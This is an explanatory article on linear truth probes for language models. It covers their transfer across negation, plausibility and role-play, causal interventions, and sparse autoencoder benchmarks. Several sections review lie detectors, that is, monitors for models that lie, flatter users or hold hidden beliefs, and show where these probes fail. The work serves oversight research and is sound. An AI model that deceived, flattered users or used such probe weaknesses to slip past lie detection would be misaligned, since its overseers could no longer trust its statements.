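Nobody can list every variable a language model should represent, so evaluators usually look for one property at a time. Their main tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing text. The property is often whether a statement is true, partly because a reliable truth probe could detect when a model produces a statement that its activations represent as false.

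Most truth probes are linear. An evaluator runs the model on statements labelled true or false, records the activation vector h at the last word or full stop, and fits a weight vector w that makes the score w · h high for true statements and low for false ones. Researchers call w a truth direction.

Training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another is an invariance test. Each dataset is an environment, which may differ from the training data in topic, phrasing or use of the word "not". The representation is the single feature w · h, and the target is whether the statement is true. The test is more lenient than most conditions for invariance because many studies report only the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores within a dataset. A probe can have a perfect AUC on two datasets even if the same score indicates a true statement in one and a false statement in the other.

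### Negation as an environment

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a probe design by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. They trained probes on simple statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. On scientific facts, a new topic, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. But on negated versions of such statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

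A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated statements, because each of its correct answers would have become a mistake. These probes therefore responded to negation, but not reliably.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a property that correlates with truth only in the training data. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" and "easily verified online". Better datasets can rule out some of these, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that any dataset can rule out all of them, because researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to be widely believed and easy to verify.

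### Separating truth from plausibility

Plausibility is one property that can coincide with truth. Suppose that every training statement has the form "The city of Paris is in France", so the true statements are also likely pieces of text and the false ones are unlikely. Let T be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let P be +1 for plausible statements and −1 for implausible ones, and let the activations contain two features:

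truth feature = T + noise
plausibility feature = 2P + noise

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. Since truth (T) and plausibility (P) are equal throughout training, the best linear probe weights each feature by its strength, so its score is the truth feature plus twice the plausibility feature. This probe is right 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy would not fall on statements about companies or animals if truth and plausibility coincided there too.

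The evaluator therefore needs true statements that are implausible and false statements that are plausible. Negation provides both:

| Statement | True | Plausible | Probe trained on the first two kinds | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | 9.0% | 84.1% |
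| Paris is not in France | no | yes | 9.0% | 84.1% |

When the training data contain equal numbers of all four kinds, plausibility no longer predicts truth, so the probe gives it no weight. The other probe is more accurate on the first two kinds because it uses plausibility, so its higher accuracy there doesn't show that it is better at detecting truth.

A probe can be accurate on the last two kinds and still use plausibility. If the truth feature were twice as strong as the plausibility feature, a probe trained on the first two kinds would use both features but still be right 91% of the time on the last two. Poor accuracy on the last two could mean that the probe relies on plausibility or that the model handles "not" badly. A second dataset that separates truth from plausibility without negation would help distinguish these explanations.

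### The Geometry of Truth

Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark built datasets with these problems in mind for *The Geometry of Truth*. The datasets contain short statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark used them with LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For some datasets, they report how strongly truth correlates with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text.

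| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 0.95 |
| Negated meanings of Spanish words | −0.89 |

The correlation is negative for negated statements because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

In the two larger models, probes trained on the number comparisons classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly. Truth and plausibility nearly coincide for these statements, so a probe could reach this accuracy by tracking either one, although transfer between such different topics is still impressive. Two other results distinguish truth from plausibility. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy on the negated Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe only on plausibility,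 using non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It did well on the ordinary Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where truth and plausibility conflict.

Transfer also improved with model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the activations for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated true from false statements in opposite directions, while in the largest model they did so in a common direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise finds consistent truth directions only in more capable models, though it cautions that the probes may measure something other than truth.

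Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model might learn such a direction. If true statements tend to appear together, and false ones do too, a model can better predict the next words by recognising which kind of text it is processing. Their one-layer model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements.

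### Transfer in newer models

Whether a probe works on negated statements can depend on which layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe on city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new city statements. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This did not happen in the middle layers. An evaluator who tested only an early layer would wrongly conclude that the model has no truth direction that also works on negated statements.

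The probes still failed on harder statements. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on similar statements about two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on this task, while a probe trained on the task itself reached 0.82. The direction a probe learned also changed when the model was asked whether a statement was correct instead of just being shown the statement. For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles.

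Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but they barely beat chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or when it was told to be dishonest and so was expected to make false statements. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction that training on one dataset fails to find. But a sum of several directions, each useful for only one kind of statement, would also do well on every dataset. Training on all but one kind of statement and testing on the one left out would help distinguish between these explanations.

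They also report that a measure of similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The measure is the angle between the two probes' directions, adjusted for how the test activations vary, which makes it equal to the correlation between the probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on that kind of data and separates its classes almost perfectly, so we should expect the measure to track transfer closely, and the result explains little about why transfer succeeds or fails.

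A failure to transfer can mean that the probe learned the wrong direction or that the information is missing from the activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined the second possibility in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training and testing probes on text altered in the same way, by typos, unusual word order or translation into another language. This resembles Galstyan and colleagues' measure of test set inseparability. Llama-3.1-8B's probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but the AUC fell as the model assigned the text lower probability. The same decline appeared across ten models, so retraining the probe does not fully solve the problem. Heavy typos may make some statements unreadable, though this would not explain a decline on clean translations.

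### Probes under role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The original data paired true answers from an ordinary assistant with false answers from a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction to play a character. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after the same character instruction.

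Another of their tests separates truth from compliance with instructions. For example, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. The table gives the AUC on Llama-3.3-70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

| Training data for the probe | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | Truth against compliance |
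|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts stated in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe: simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A probe with an AUC near 0 may still contain information about truth that compliance outweighs, as plausibility did in the worked example.

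The new probe was trained on data similar to that of the probe in the first row, plus one extra topic and the added questions, in which the true answer is unlikely and goes against the instruction. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because its training data break the same correlation as the test. The improvement under role-play is better evidence, since the probe was not trained on those characters. Von Klinski and colleagues expect other confounding properties to remain. On Gemma 4, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of their tests for specific confounders, including compliance. But its AUC was 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction.

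Larger models do not make probes generalise reliably. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A detector that reads the model's written reasoning remained fairly accurate, at 82%, partly because Cooney had used such reasoning to verify the beliefs.

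### What an intervention adds

A probe can transfer perfectly even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to predicting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and come entirely from his advice, but he does not act on them, so they are not his beliefs. An experimenter has to change the activations to show that a direction has a causal role in the model's computation.

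Marks and Tegmark did this in four steps:

1. **Find where to intervene.** They ran the model on a true statement, copied its activation at one position into a run on a false statement, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Some influential positions lay at the end of the statement, where the model could have stored a judgement about the whole of it.
2. **Choose a direction.** They used directions from logistic regression and from the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.
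3. **Shift the activations.** They added the direction to the activations for false Spanish statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled it so that, by the probe's measure, the shift turned the average false statement into the average true one.
4. **Measure the effect.** They recorded the model's probability of answering "TRUE" minus its probability of answering "FALSE", and expressed the change as a share of the original gap between true and false statements.

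Suppose this difference averages −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones. If the shift raises the average for false statements to +0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the shift left that average unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it raised the average to the normal level for true statements.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
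|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Plausibility only, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Plausibility only, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The truth probes in the first two rows classify the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions have very different effects on the smaller model's output. A direction that classifies well therefore may not strongly influence the output.

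The third row shows why an intervention cannot establish what a direction means. A direction learned from plausibility alone, without any factual statements, still moved the answers a long way. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and plausibility almost coincide in the Spanish statements. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would be more informative, because adding a truth direction should always push the answer towards "TRUE", but making "does not mean 'meat'" seem more plausible need not make it seem more true. Changing the answer words would also show whether the direction affects the model's judgement or only makes the word "TRUE" more likely.

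A failed intervention is weak evidence too. The model may store the same information in several places, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong layer or pushed the activations outside their normal range. Ying and colleagues found that shifting activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while shifting them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. The model may not use the general direction to produce answers, or it may use the same information in another form.

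### Combining the two tests

| Transfer | Intervention | What the results support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model uses information that tracks truth in the tested datasets, though it may be a property that coincides with truth in all of them | Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means direction from cities and negated cities |
| Succeeds | Fails | The activations contain the information, but there is no evidence that the model uses it in this form | Ying and colleagues' general direction |
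| Fails | Succeeds | The model uses the direction, probably for a property that matches truth in only some datasets | Marks and Tegmark's plausibility direction |
| Fails | Fails | The probe probably fitted a peculiarity of its training data, though the model may represent truth in another direction | A probe that detects sentence length |

An evaluator can strengthen the first result by running both tests on data that separate truth from the other properties the probe is most likely to track, such as plausibility. Testing on more topics adds little if the true statements are also the plausible ones in every topic.

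### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that the evaluator has chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders are instead meant to break activations into meaningful features without labels. They turn each activation vector into a longer list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero, and reconstruct the original vector from them. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature that the model uses. Nobody knows a real language model's true features, so researchers compare autoencoders using indirect measures.

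Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked three of these measures on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features:

- **Sparse probing** trains a probe that can use only k latents to detect a concept. High accuracy with a small k suggests that a few latents capture the concept.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then sets to zero the N latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more this damages that probe than the others.
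- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then removes the N latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each and measured their true quality with a version of the MCC that compares the learned directions with the known ones. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark score and this measure. Sparse probing used k = 1, 4 and 16, and the other two benchmarks used N = 10, 100 and 500.

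| Benchmark | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

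With 35 autoencoders, a correlation has a standard error of up to about 0.17, so small differences in the table mean little. Sparse probing correlates reasonably well with true quality, but targeted probe perturbation does not correlate with it at the usual setting of N = 10. Targeted probe perturbation does better on the rare features, which Chanin included as a control because autoencoders of this size should not have learned them, so it may be measuring something other than true quality. On the real model Gemma-2-2b, its score at N = 500 fell as the autoencoders trained. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at N = 10.

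Targeted probe perturbation involves an intervention, but it measures the effect on other probes rather than on the language model's output, so it cannot show that the model uses the latents. The artificial data suggest that it is also a poor measure of whether the latents match real features.

At k = 16, sparse probing for single common features barely distinguished good autoencoders from mediocre ones. Almost every autoencoder scored above 99% accuracy, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also used a second measure of true quality, which checks whether latents are active at the right times. Its correlation with sparse probing for single features was 0.46 at k = 4 but −0.22 at k = 16.
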